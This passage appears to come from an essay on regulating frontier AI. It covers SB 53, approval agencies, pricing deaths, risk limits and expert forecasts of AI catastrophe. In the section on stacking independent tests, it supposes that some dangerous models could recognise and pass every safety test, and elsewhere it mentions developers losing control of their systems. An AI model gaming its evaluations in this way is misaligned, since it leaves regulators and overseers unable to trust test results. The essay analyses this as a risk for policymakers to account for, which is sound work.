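The main law now in operation is California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. As Anthropic pointed out when it endorsed the bill, developers that break their published commitments face monetary penalties. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold where the strictest duties begin.

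In California, each company writes its own safety standard. The state checks whether the company follows it but cannot block a model's release. A stronger bill, SB 1047, would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that state and international rules are converging on published safety frameworks, which are also the least demanding requirement for companies.

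Federal testing has mostly been voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to give CAISI's predecessor access to major models before and after release. Companies can learn something useful from such testing, and the testers learn how to test, but neither side has to act on the results. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), and a coalition that included Consumer Reports objected that such commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for mandatory, independent audits and standards set by the government.

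The White House has moved some way towards compulsion without a statute. Hashim and colleagues report that its task force on superintelligence gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. They also say that MONITOR's licensing system would formalise the administration's current approach. Unlike a statute, which also binds the next president, that approach can change whenever the president chooses.

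Britain has the strongest public testing body, the AI Security Institute, but has resisted making its tests compulsory. The Labour government elected in 2024 had promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but the institute still depends on their cooperation. It can only report what it finds, and has no veto like the one NICE has over what the NHS buys. When it found a jailbreak in Fable 5 within hours, it had no power to delay the release.

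### An approval agency for AI

People who want a regulator with a veto usually point to the FDA. Daniel Carpenter, who has written a history of that agency, and Carson Ezell examine the comparison in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must run a minimum set of experiments and obtain a government licence that depends at least partly on the results.

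Licensing is appealing because of the experiments it produces. Drug companies pay for large trials because they cannot sell their drugs without them, and no company would otherwise have a reason to pay for the knowledge the trials produce. Doctors can then prescribe a new drug without checking the evidence themselves. In value-of-information terms, licensing makes the party with the most to gain from adoption pay for the study before sales make the study harder to run.

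Carpenter and Ezell thought a simple copy of drug approval would fit AI badly, for four reasons. A regulator would find it hard to define the product, because one model can sit inside thousands of applications and change with each update. The harms are more deeply uncertain than a drug's side effects, because nobody can list them in advance, let alone assign them probabilities. Some risks can spread, so limiting who uses a model does not limit who gets hurt. Responsibility also lies with many actors, including the developer, the company that builds a product on the model and the person who modifies it.

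Hill and colleagues faced the same objection about the product at NICE, and a fingerprint of the exact weights partly answers it. The objection about spreading risk is harder to answer. A drug in a company's warehouse hurts nobody, so an agency can wait for an application. A model may do harm while the company is still using it internally, or after somebody steals it, so a regulator that begins work at the point of sale would begin too late. This favours the SAFE AI Act's evaluators over a licence for release alone. It also favours the suggestion of the policy researcher Helen Toner, whom Axios quotes, to assess the most capable models inside each company every quarter or so.

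Neither of these arrangements removes the uncertainty about harms. The FDA can demand a trial with a fixed outcome because it knows which outcome matters. An AI agency with a veto but no agreed test would have to rely on its own judgement, and would face challenges from companies and pressure from politicians. Without ruling out approval, Carpenter and Ezell proposed that governments learn from lighter forms of regulation and from better testing methods before settling on a design.

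### Asking for evidence before regulating

That advice can turn into a reason to do nothing. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that if legislators demand too much evidence before they act, they will systematically neglect some risks, because new and poorly understood dangers have the least evidence behind them. Industry has also used the demand for proof to delay regulation, as it did over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. Casper and colleagues still want regulation to be based on evidence, but argue that the first rules should help produce it. They list 15 regulatory goals that would help governments identify and study risks.

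Claxton distinguished adopting a treatment from researching it. Similarly, a legislature that will not restrict models on present evidence can still pay for testers and require companies to disclose information and report incidents. These measures cost little if the danger turns out to be small, and a legislature can repeal them.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a requirement to pass an assessment before release would be only as effective as CAISI's capacity allows, because the agency would have to keep up with every frontier model. It adds that, with only about five frontier developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a new market of private assessors.

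Some proposals would build the capacity to measure AI research before anyone agrees on a veto. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can research and develop their successors on their own, according to the Office of Congressman Whitesides. The sponsors present it as a response to the July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The bill would not slow AI research, but the government would need to measure the speed of that research to enforce a limit on it.

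A small example with invented numbers shows the value of building an agency first. Suppose there is a 20% chance that strict rules will prove necessary within two years. If they do, having them in force from the start is worth 100 units. If they do not, imposing them costs 30 units. An agency costs 4 units.

- Imposing the rules now is worth 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 30 − 4 = −8.
- Building only the agency, and imposing rules if the need becomes clear, captures 80 of the 100 units. It is worth 0.2 × 80 − 4 = 12.
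- Doing nothing until the need is clear means setting up an agency in a hurry. If that captures only 25 units after costs, it is worth 0.2 × 25 = 5.

In the example, building the agency is better than doing nothing if it costs less than 11, and better than imposing strict rules now if the chance of needing them is no higher than 60%. People who disagree widely about the danger could therefore support the same first step. The example assumes that the legislature will act when the agency reports a danger; otherwise, the agency would add a cost and bring no benefit.

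### The missing unit

Even a regulator with a veto and good tests would need a way to weigh harm against benefit. NICE uses the QALY for this. Anthropic's draft and California's SB 53 both set a threshold of $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. If those two harms are equally bad, one death is equivalent to $20 million in damage. This is rough because a serious injury counts the same as a death, and the drafters probably chose round numbers without meaning to put a price on a death. The New York legislature set the thresholds in its 2025 RAISE Act at 100 people and $1 billion, which would imply $10 million per death.

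Suppose a regulator expects a release to bring $2.2 billion of benefit and to cause 150 deaths, perhaps through bad medical advice and more effective cybercrime. In 2024, the US Department of Transportation valued a prevented death at $13.7 million when judging safety measures for roads and aircraft. A person who loses 40 years in full health loses 40 QALYs, which NICE would value at only £1.4 million, or a little under $2 million, at the top of its current threshold range.

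| Value of a death | Cost of 150 deaths | Net benefit of release |
|---|---|---|
| About $1.9 million (NICE's threshold) | $0.28 billion | +$1.9 billion |
| $13.7 million (Department of Transportation) | $2.06 billion | +$0.15 billion |
| $20 million (implied by the bills) | $3.00 billion | −$0.80 billion |

The same release passes using one official figure and fails using the figure implied by the legislation. NICE's figure is so much lower because it measures what the NHS could otherwise buy with the money, rather than how much people would pay to avoid dying. It is therefore the wrong figure for a decision outside a fixed health budget.

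Some harms count toward neither half of the threshold. A model might help a government watch its citizens, weaken trust in elections or leave people dependent on it for company. Developers might gradually lose control of systems they rely on, with no deaths or financial damage until much later. The threshold can also miss harm spread across many incidents. If criminals used a model to steal $20,000 from each of 100,000 people, the loss would be $2 billion, but SB 53 counts damage from a single incident, and each theft would fall far below its limit.

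#### Money values

One reply is to put a price on everything. This works fairly well for deaths, injuries and theft, and it forces the regulator to show its reasoning. Economists derive the value of a prevented death mostly from people's choices about small risks, such as taking a dangerous job for extra pay. It is hard to justify using that value for a release that might kill 150 people who accepted no risk, and no comparable market exists for pricing a fair election.

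A regulator does not need to set an exact dollar value on a death, though. In the example, the release breaks even at $14.7 million per death, so the committee only has to decide whether to value a death at more or less than that. It should also check the other figures, because if the benefit were 7% lower, the release would fail at $13.7 million too.

Officials who put different dollar values on a death can still agree that research is worth funding. Suppose the 150 deaths are an average of two equally likely cases, 50 deaths and 250. An official who used $13.7 million per death would release the model on present evidence, and learning the true number first would be worth about $610 million. An official who used $20 million would refuse, and learning the true number would be worth $600 million. Both should agree to pay for the study, and if the release could not be undone, both should prefer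 to hold the model back until a quick study is finished. They would disagree about the study only if one of them valued a death below $8.8 million or above $44 million, because then neither result would change that official's decision.

#### Several criteria side by side

A regulator could instead score each option on several criteria, such as economic benefit, lives and human control, each in its own unit. Committees routinely do this informally. NICE gives extra weight to QALYs gained by people with severe diseases, so even the QALY as NICE uses it reflects judgements of this kind.

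Without weights, the scores can settle a choice only when one option is at least as good as the others on every criterion. Weights set how much of one criterion is worth giving up for another, as prices would. Suppose public release scores 100 for economic benefit, 40 for lives and 20 for human control, while restricted release scores 40, 80 and 70. If the weights are 60%, 20% and 20%, public release wins by 72 to 54. At 40%, 30% and 30%, restricted release wins by 61 to 58. Research can't establish which weights are right, so a value-of-information analysis has to take them from somebody with the authority to choose. Scoring does help by keeping human control in the analysis, since a calculation in dollars would probably leave it out.

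#### Fixed limits

The last reply is to set a limit on risk that applies however large the benefit. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, treats a risk of death to a member of the public above about 1 in 10,000 a year as intolerable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. In between, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly out of proportion to the gain.

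Used alone, a cap of 100 expected deaths would block the release in the example even if its benefit were $200 billion, and would allow a release with 90 expected deaths and no benefit. A cap on each release also does not limit the total, so ten developers who each stayed just under it could together cause nearly 1,000 deaths. The British arrangement avoids the first problem by weighing costs and benefits below the limit, and a regulator could deal with the second by capping the total.

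Confirming that an AI system fails no more than once in 10,000 tasks would take about 30,000 test runs without a failure. A limit on catastrophic risk would be stricter, and no feasible number of runs could confirm that a system meets it.

I still expect a limit to work better than a price for the worst harms, because legislators can agree that an outcome is unacceptable without agreeing on a monetary value for it.

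## Very large losses: what forecasts of AI catastrophe do to the calculation

To apply a limit on risk, a regulator needs some idea of how likely the harm is. Human extinction has no past frequency, so the available figures come from forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, has collected many of these estimates.

### Forecasts of extinction and catastrophe

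In 2022 the institute ran a four-month tournament with 89 specialists in various global dangers and 80 "superforecasters", people with a strong record on questions that resolve within a year or two. A summary written with Rose Hadshar gives their median estimates for AI. In May and June 2026 the institute surveyed a different panel of experts about a lesser catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within five years.

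| Forecasters | Extinction from AI by 2100 | More than 10% dead from AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | 2.13% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | 3% | 12% |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | – | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | – | 10% |

The 2026 figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' overall estimate as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050.

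Participants in the 2022 tournament could win money for persuading one another, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side materially changed the other's views. The specialists most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, so the next few years may do little to show who is right. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters have done worse on AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most.

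Estimates also depend on how a survey asks the question. Readers of the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noticed that members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute expected a weaker effect among specialists and superforecasters but had no data on it.

### Questions that move beliefs and questions that change decisions

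People who disagree this much might still agree on what would change their minds. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 specialists and three superforecasters, asking each for plausible events that would greatly raise or lower their estimate of the probability of extinction. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions. One was whether, by 2030, AI systems will have shut a large number of people out of their bank accounts, elections, the internet or certain housing and jobs. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if it happened.

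McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by a quantity that they also call the value of information:

$$VOI(c) = P(c)\,D\big[P(U|c)\,\|\,P(U)\big] + P(\lnot c)\,D\big[P(U|\lnot c)\,\|\,P(U)\big]$$

Here *c* is the event, *U* is extinction by 2100, and *D*, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new belief is from the old one. A question scores highly if its answer would probably change the forecaster's belief a lot. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews scored nine times as high on average as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. The superforecasters' top question was whether AI will unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050 and the response will fail to make a repeat less likely. Its answer would give them about 6% of the information they would get from knowing for certain whether AI causes extinction.

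This formula does not include a decision. In HTA, information has value only if it could change what somebody does, so a question can rank highly by this formula and still have no value in HTA. One superforecaster put the chance of extinction at 0.1% and the chance of the lockout event at 0.5%, but would raise the extinction estimate to 10% if the event happened. For this forecaster, the question about the event provided 25% of the maximum possible information.

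Now suppose that this forecaster must decide whether to release a model. Release brings a gain *B* if the model is safe and a loss *L* if it causes extinction, and refusal brings neither. With a probability *p* of extinction, release is worth (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*, so it is right only if

$$p < \frac{B}{B+L}$$

The table sets *B* at 1 and assumes that the decision can wait until the forecaster knows whether the event has happened.

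| Loss | Highest acceptable *p* | Decision now | Effect of the answer | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.7% | Release | None | 0 |
| 50 | 2.0% | Release | Refuse if the event happens | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Refuse, narrowly | Release if it does not happen | 0.49 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | Refuse | None | 0 |

The forecaster's beliefs are the same in every row, and so is the score on the formula above.

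The superforecasters' combined forecasts have a similar limit. Seven of them considered four of the best questions together, starting from an average extinction risk of 0.94%. If all four events happened, their estimate would rise 10.7-fold, to about 10%, and if none did, it would fall to about 0.3%. Knowing all four answers could change a release decision only if the loss were between about 9 and 350 times the benefit. If the loss were 10,000 times the benefit, they should refuse release whatever the answers.

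Some forecasts are closer to what a regulator can control. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 generalists estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, and how that risk would change if AI models reached certain abilities and if governments or developers adopted certain safeguards. These estimates could directly change which safeguards a regulator chooses.

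Such forecasts used to need dozens of interviews, but AI may produce them with much less work. The institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) has a group of AI models forecast catastrophic risks every week, including how the risks would change if AI progress sped up or slowed down. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but it is still unclear how well they do on conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?"). Regulators need answers to conditional questions.

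### Why an enormous loss does not make information priceless

Even if extinction is a near-infinite loss, a study that might reveal the danger has limited value, because it can't be worth more than the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). If *p* is low enough for release to be right, the EVPI is *pL*, the expected loss that perfect information would prevent. If *p* is higher, the regulator already refuses release, and the EVPI is (1 − *p*)*B*, the expected benefit of releasing the model if it proves safe. The table uses the two extinction forecasts from 2022, again with *B* = 1.

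| Loss | Highest acceptable *p* | EVPI at 0.38% | EVPI at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 0.04 (release) | 0.30 (release) |
| 100 | 0.99% | 0.38 (release) | 0.97 (refuse) |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1.00 (refuse) | 0.97 (refuse) |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1.00 (refuse) | 0.97 (refuse) |

The EVPI never exceeds the benefit of release. Once the loss is large enough to justify refusing release, making it a hundred times larger doesn't increase the value of a study, because the regulator is already avoiding the loss.

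Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocks making up a number for the probability of doom. The column cites Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills everyone at over 10%. Harford is right that such numbers look more exact than they are, but a developer who releases a model implies a probability even without stating one. Anyone who releases a model while believing the possible loss is 10,000 times the benefit is acting as if the risk were below 0.01%.

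### Getting below one in 10,000

To lower its risk estimate from the superforecasters' 0.38% to 0.01%, a regulator needs evidence that is about 38 times as likely if the model is safe as if it is dangerous. If the regulator starts from the specialists' 3%, the evidence has to be about 309 times as likely. A single test that never fails a safe model would have to catch 97.4% of dangerous models in the first case and 99.7% in the second.

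Several weaker tests could together provide the same evidence if they were independent. If a test catches 80% of dangerous models and never fails a safe one, a safe model is five times as likely to pass as a dangerous one. Three independent tests of this kind give a factor of 125, and four give 625. But if 5% of dangerous models can recognise and pass every test, no number of tests gives a factor above 20, which is too low even for the superforecasters' starting point. A factor of 309 would require that no more than about 1 in 300 dangerous models have this ability.

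The regulator could instead count failures, but showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.01% again takes about 30,000 independent trials with no failures. Here the 0.01% also covers everything a model does from release until retirement, so each trial would have to be equivalent to a complete release, not a single task.

The forecasts also cover all AI up to 2100, and a single release accounts for only part of that risk. If the specialists' 3% were divided equally among 300 similar releases, each would add about 0.01%, which is at the limit. Nobody knows how to divide the risk among releases, and a model that helps to build its successors may account for more than an equal share.

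### How large the loss is compared with the benefit

Whether the ratio of 10,000 is extreme depends on the alternative to release. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected American life expectancy in 2100 to reach 95 with rapid AI progress and 85 with slow progress. Suppose, generously, that advanced AI would give ten more years to each of the 8 billion people alive today, or 80 billion years of life. If they have 40 years left on average, they would lose 320 billion years to extinction. The loss is then only four times the benefit, and if the choice were between advanced AI now and never, release would be right at any extinction risk below 20%.

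Most proposals, however, would delay a model rather than ban it permanently. About 60 million people die each year, so if the model would have given each of them ten more years, a year's delay would lose 600 million years of life. Extinction would lose more than 500 times as many, so the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by about 0.19 percentage points. For a three-week delay, the loss from extinction is a little over 9,000 times the loss from waiting. A loss of 10,000 times the benefit is therefore a reasonable figure for a short delay, even for someone who gives no weight to future generations.

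The same distinction matters in models of economic growth. The economist Charles Jones has modelled how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for much faster growth. In *The AI Dilemma*, a forum post that summarises and extends his model, the case for accepting a high risk weakens if the economy can also grow without advanced AI.

### When the expected loss has no limit

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2008), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that the expected loss from some catastrophes has no finite value, using climate change as his main example. This result, known as the dismal theorem, rests on two assumptions.

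An extra pound is worth more to a poor society than to a rich one. Economists often assume that its worth is proportional to *C*^(−η), where *C* is consumption and η is a positive constant, so it rises without limit as consumption approaches zero.

Nobody knows how widely the possible outcomes vary. If analysts knew the spread, they might use a normal distribution, in which an outcome five standard deviations below the average has a chance of about 1 in 3.5 million. If they have to estimate the spread from a few observations, the appropriate distribution has a fat tail, meaning that probabilities fall much more slowly as outcomes become more extreme. With three degrees of freedom, roughly what four observations provide, the chance is about 1 in 130 for an outcome five units of estimated spread below the average, and about 1 in 940 for one ten units below.

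Suppose each unit of loss is a fall of 1 in the logarithm of consumption, and η is 2. Between losses of five and ten units, the probability falls about sevenfold, but the value of an extra pound rises about 22,000-fold. For larger losses, this value keeps growing faster than the probability shrinks, so the average value of an extra pound is infinite. Taken literally, the theorem implies that society should give up almost everything it has today to make the worst future slightly less bad.

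If *L* is infinite, the highest acceptable *p* is zero, so a regulator should refuse any model that has any chance of causing such a loss. Even then, information is worth no more than *B*. But refusal could carry a chance of infinite loss too, for example if a safe AI would have stopped a pandemic that ended civilisation. The regulator would then have to compare two infinite expected losses, and the calculation would give no answer.

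William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only under special assumptions, and that the same reasoning would require almost unlimited spending on any remote catastrophe with a fat tail, such as an asteroid strike. Robert Pindyck argued that the value of an extra pound must have a ceiling, which makes the expected loss finite. A thin-tailed distribution can then justify as much spending as a fat-tailed one, or more. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was much more committed to the basic ideas than to the theorem's technical details. Nordhaus and Pindyck's objections defeat the infinite result, but the answer can still depend heavily on where the analyst puts the ceiling, and data about ordinary losses are little help in choosing it.

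The probability of an AI catastrophe raises a similar difficulty. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who put the risk at about 20% and sceptics who put it at 0.12%. A regulator who is unsure which group to believe should use the average, weighted by confidence in each. If the loss is 10,000 times the benefit, the expected loss equals the benefit at a probability of 0.01%. A regulator who is 99.95% sure that there is no risk, and gives the remaining 0.05% to the 20% estimate, already reaches that probability.

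Anyone could abuse a rule this sensitive by describing a disaster large enough to block a product. To guard against this, the regulator should give weight to a forecast only if there are reasons to believe it. Years of argument among specialists are a better reason than an alarming story, but they do not establish whether the weight should be 0.05% or 50%.

### Paying to lower the risk

Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), considers how much a government should spend to make a catastrophe less likely. It starts from the value of about $10 million per life that American policymakers use. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger would arrive within two decades, this could justify spending 5% of GDP each year, depending on how well the spending worked.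 In most versions of the full model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile, even with no value placed on future generations.

Jones also compares AI risk with Covid-19, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP, through reduced economic activity, to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Jones reports that many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large. The 2026 panel's figure for the period to 2030 was lower: a 0.3% chance that more than a tenth of people die, which is a mortality risk of between 0.03% and 0.3% per person. At $10 million a life, removing even a 0.03% risk completely is worth $3,000 per person, or nearly $700 a year until the end of 2030. Removing only a tenth of the risk would be worth a tenth as much, and nobody has good evidence on which of these is closer to what the money could achieve.

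In Jones's problem, the value of information grows with the size of the loss. The earlier cap applied because the regulator could avoid the loss by refusing the model. A government often can't do that, for instance if developers abroad will go ahead anyway. Suppose the chance of extinction is 3% and the loss is 10,000, measured in multiples of the benefit of release. The government can fund one of two safety programmes. One would lower the chance to 2% and the other would do nothing, but the government doesn't know which is which. Choosing at random reduces the expected loss by 50 on average and choosing correctly reduces it by 100, so learning which programme works is worth 50 times the benefit of release. A very large loss therefore makes it much more valuable to learn which safety methods work than to learn whether one avoidable release would be safe.

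### Capping the loss, limiting the risk or reducing the damage

Capping the loss, for example by counting only people alive today, keeps the calculation manageable. Shulman and Thornley defend a similar limit on political grounds. They argue that counting all future generations would justify extreme sacrifices by the present one, which democratic governments cannot ask for, while standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Counting only present people is defensible because it follows from a principle, but a cap chosen to make the numbers convenient predetermines the result. If the loss is capped at 100 times the benefit, the calculation favours release under the superforecasters' forecast but not under the specialists'. If the cap is 10,000 times the benefit, it does not favour release under either forecast. The calculation also ignores any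 harm above the cap, so a cap of a billion deaths gives no reason to stop a billion becoming eight billion.

Regulators can avoid putting a value on the loss by setting a limit on the risk. In Britain, the limit for members of the public is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. The experts' 0.3% chance of catastrophe by 2030 implies a yearly risk of death of at least 1 in 15,000 for the average person, which is close to the British limit. Their 1% estimate for rapid progress implies at least 1 in 4,500, which is well over it. Other limits are much looser. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that many risk frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, and that is about 30 times the experts' overall estimate. Regulators who use a limit have to decide where to set it instead of what *L* is. A regulator who rejects any model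 with more than a 0.01% chance of causing extinction is treating extinction as 10,000 times as bad as losing the model's benefit.

The remaining option is to make a disaster less damaging, for example by repairing software before attackers can exploit it, or by stockpiling protective equipment and vaccines. Cutting the loss 38-fold affects a release decision as much as evidence that is 38 times more likely if the model is safe than if it is dangerous, and the two effects multiply. Starting from the superforecasters' 0.38%, evidence with a factor of ten and a fourfold cut in the loss would together be enough to justify release. Preparation also works no matter who releases the model, and much of it would help in a natural epidemic.

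The case for preparation is strongest for disasters short of extinction, partly because forecasters disagree less about them. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Preparation can do much less about extinction. Shelters might save a few people, but the forecasters' definition of extinction includes outcomes with up to 5,000 survivors. For extinction, a limit is probably the best of the three options, even though regulators would have to enforce it without being able to measure the risk.
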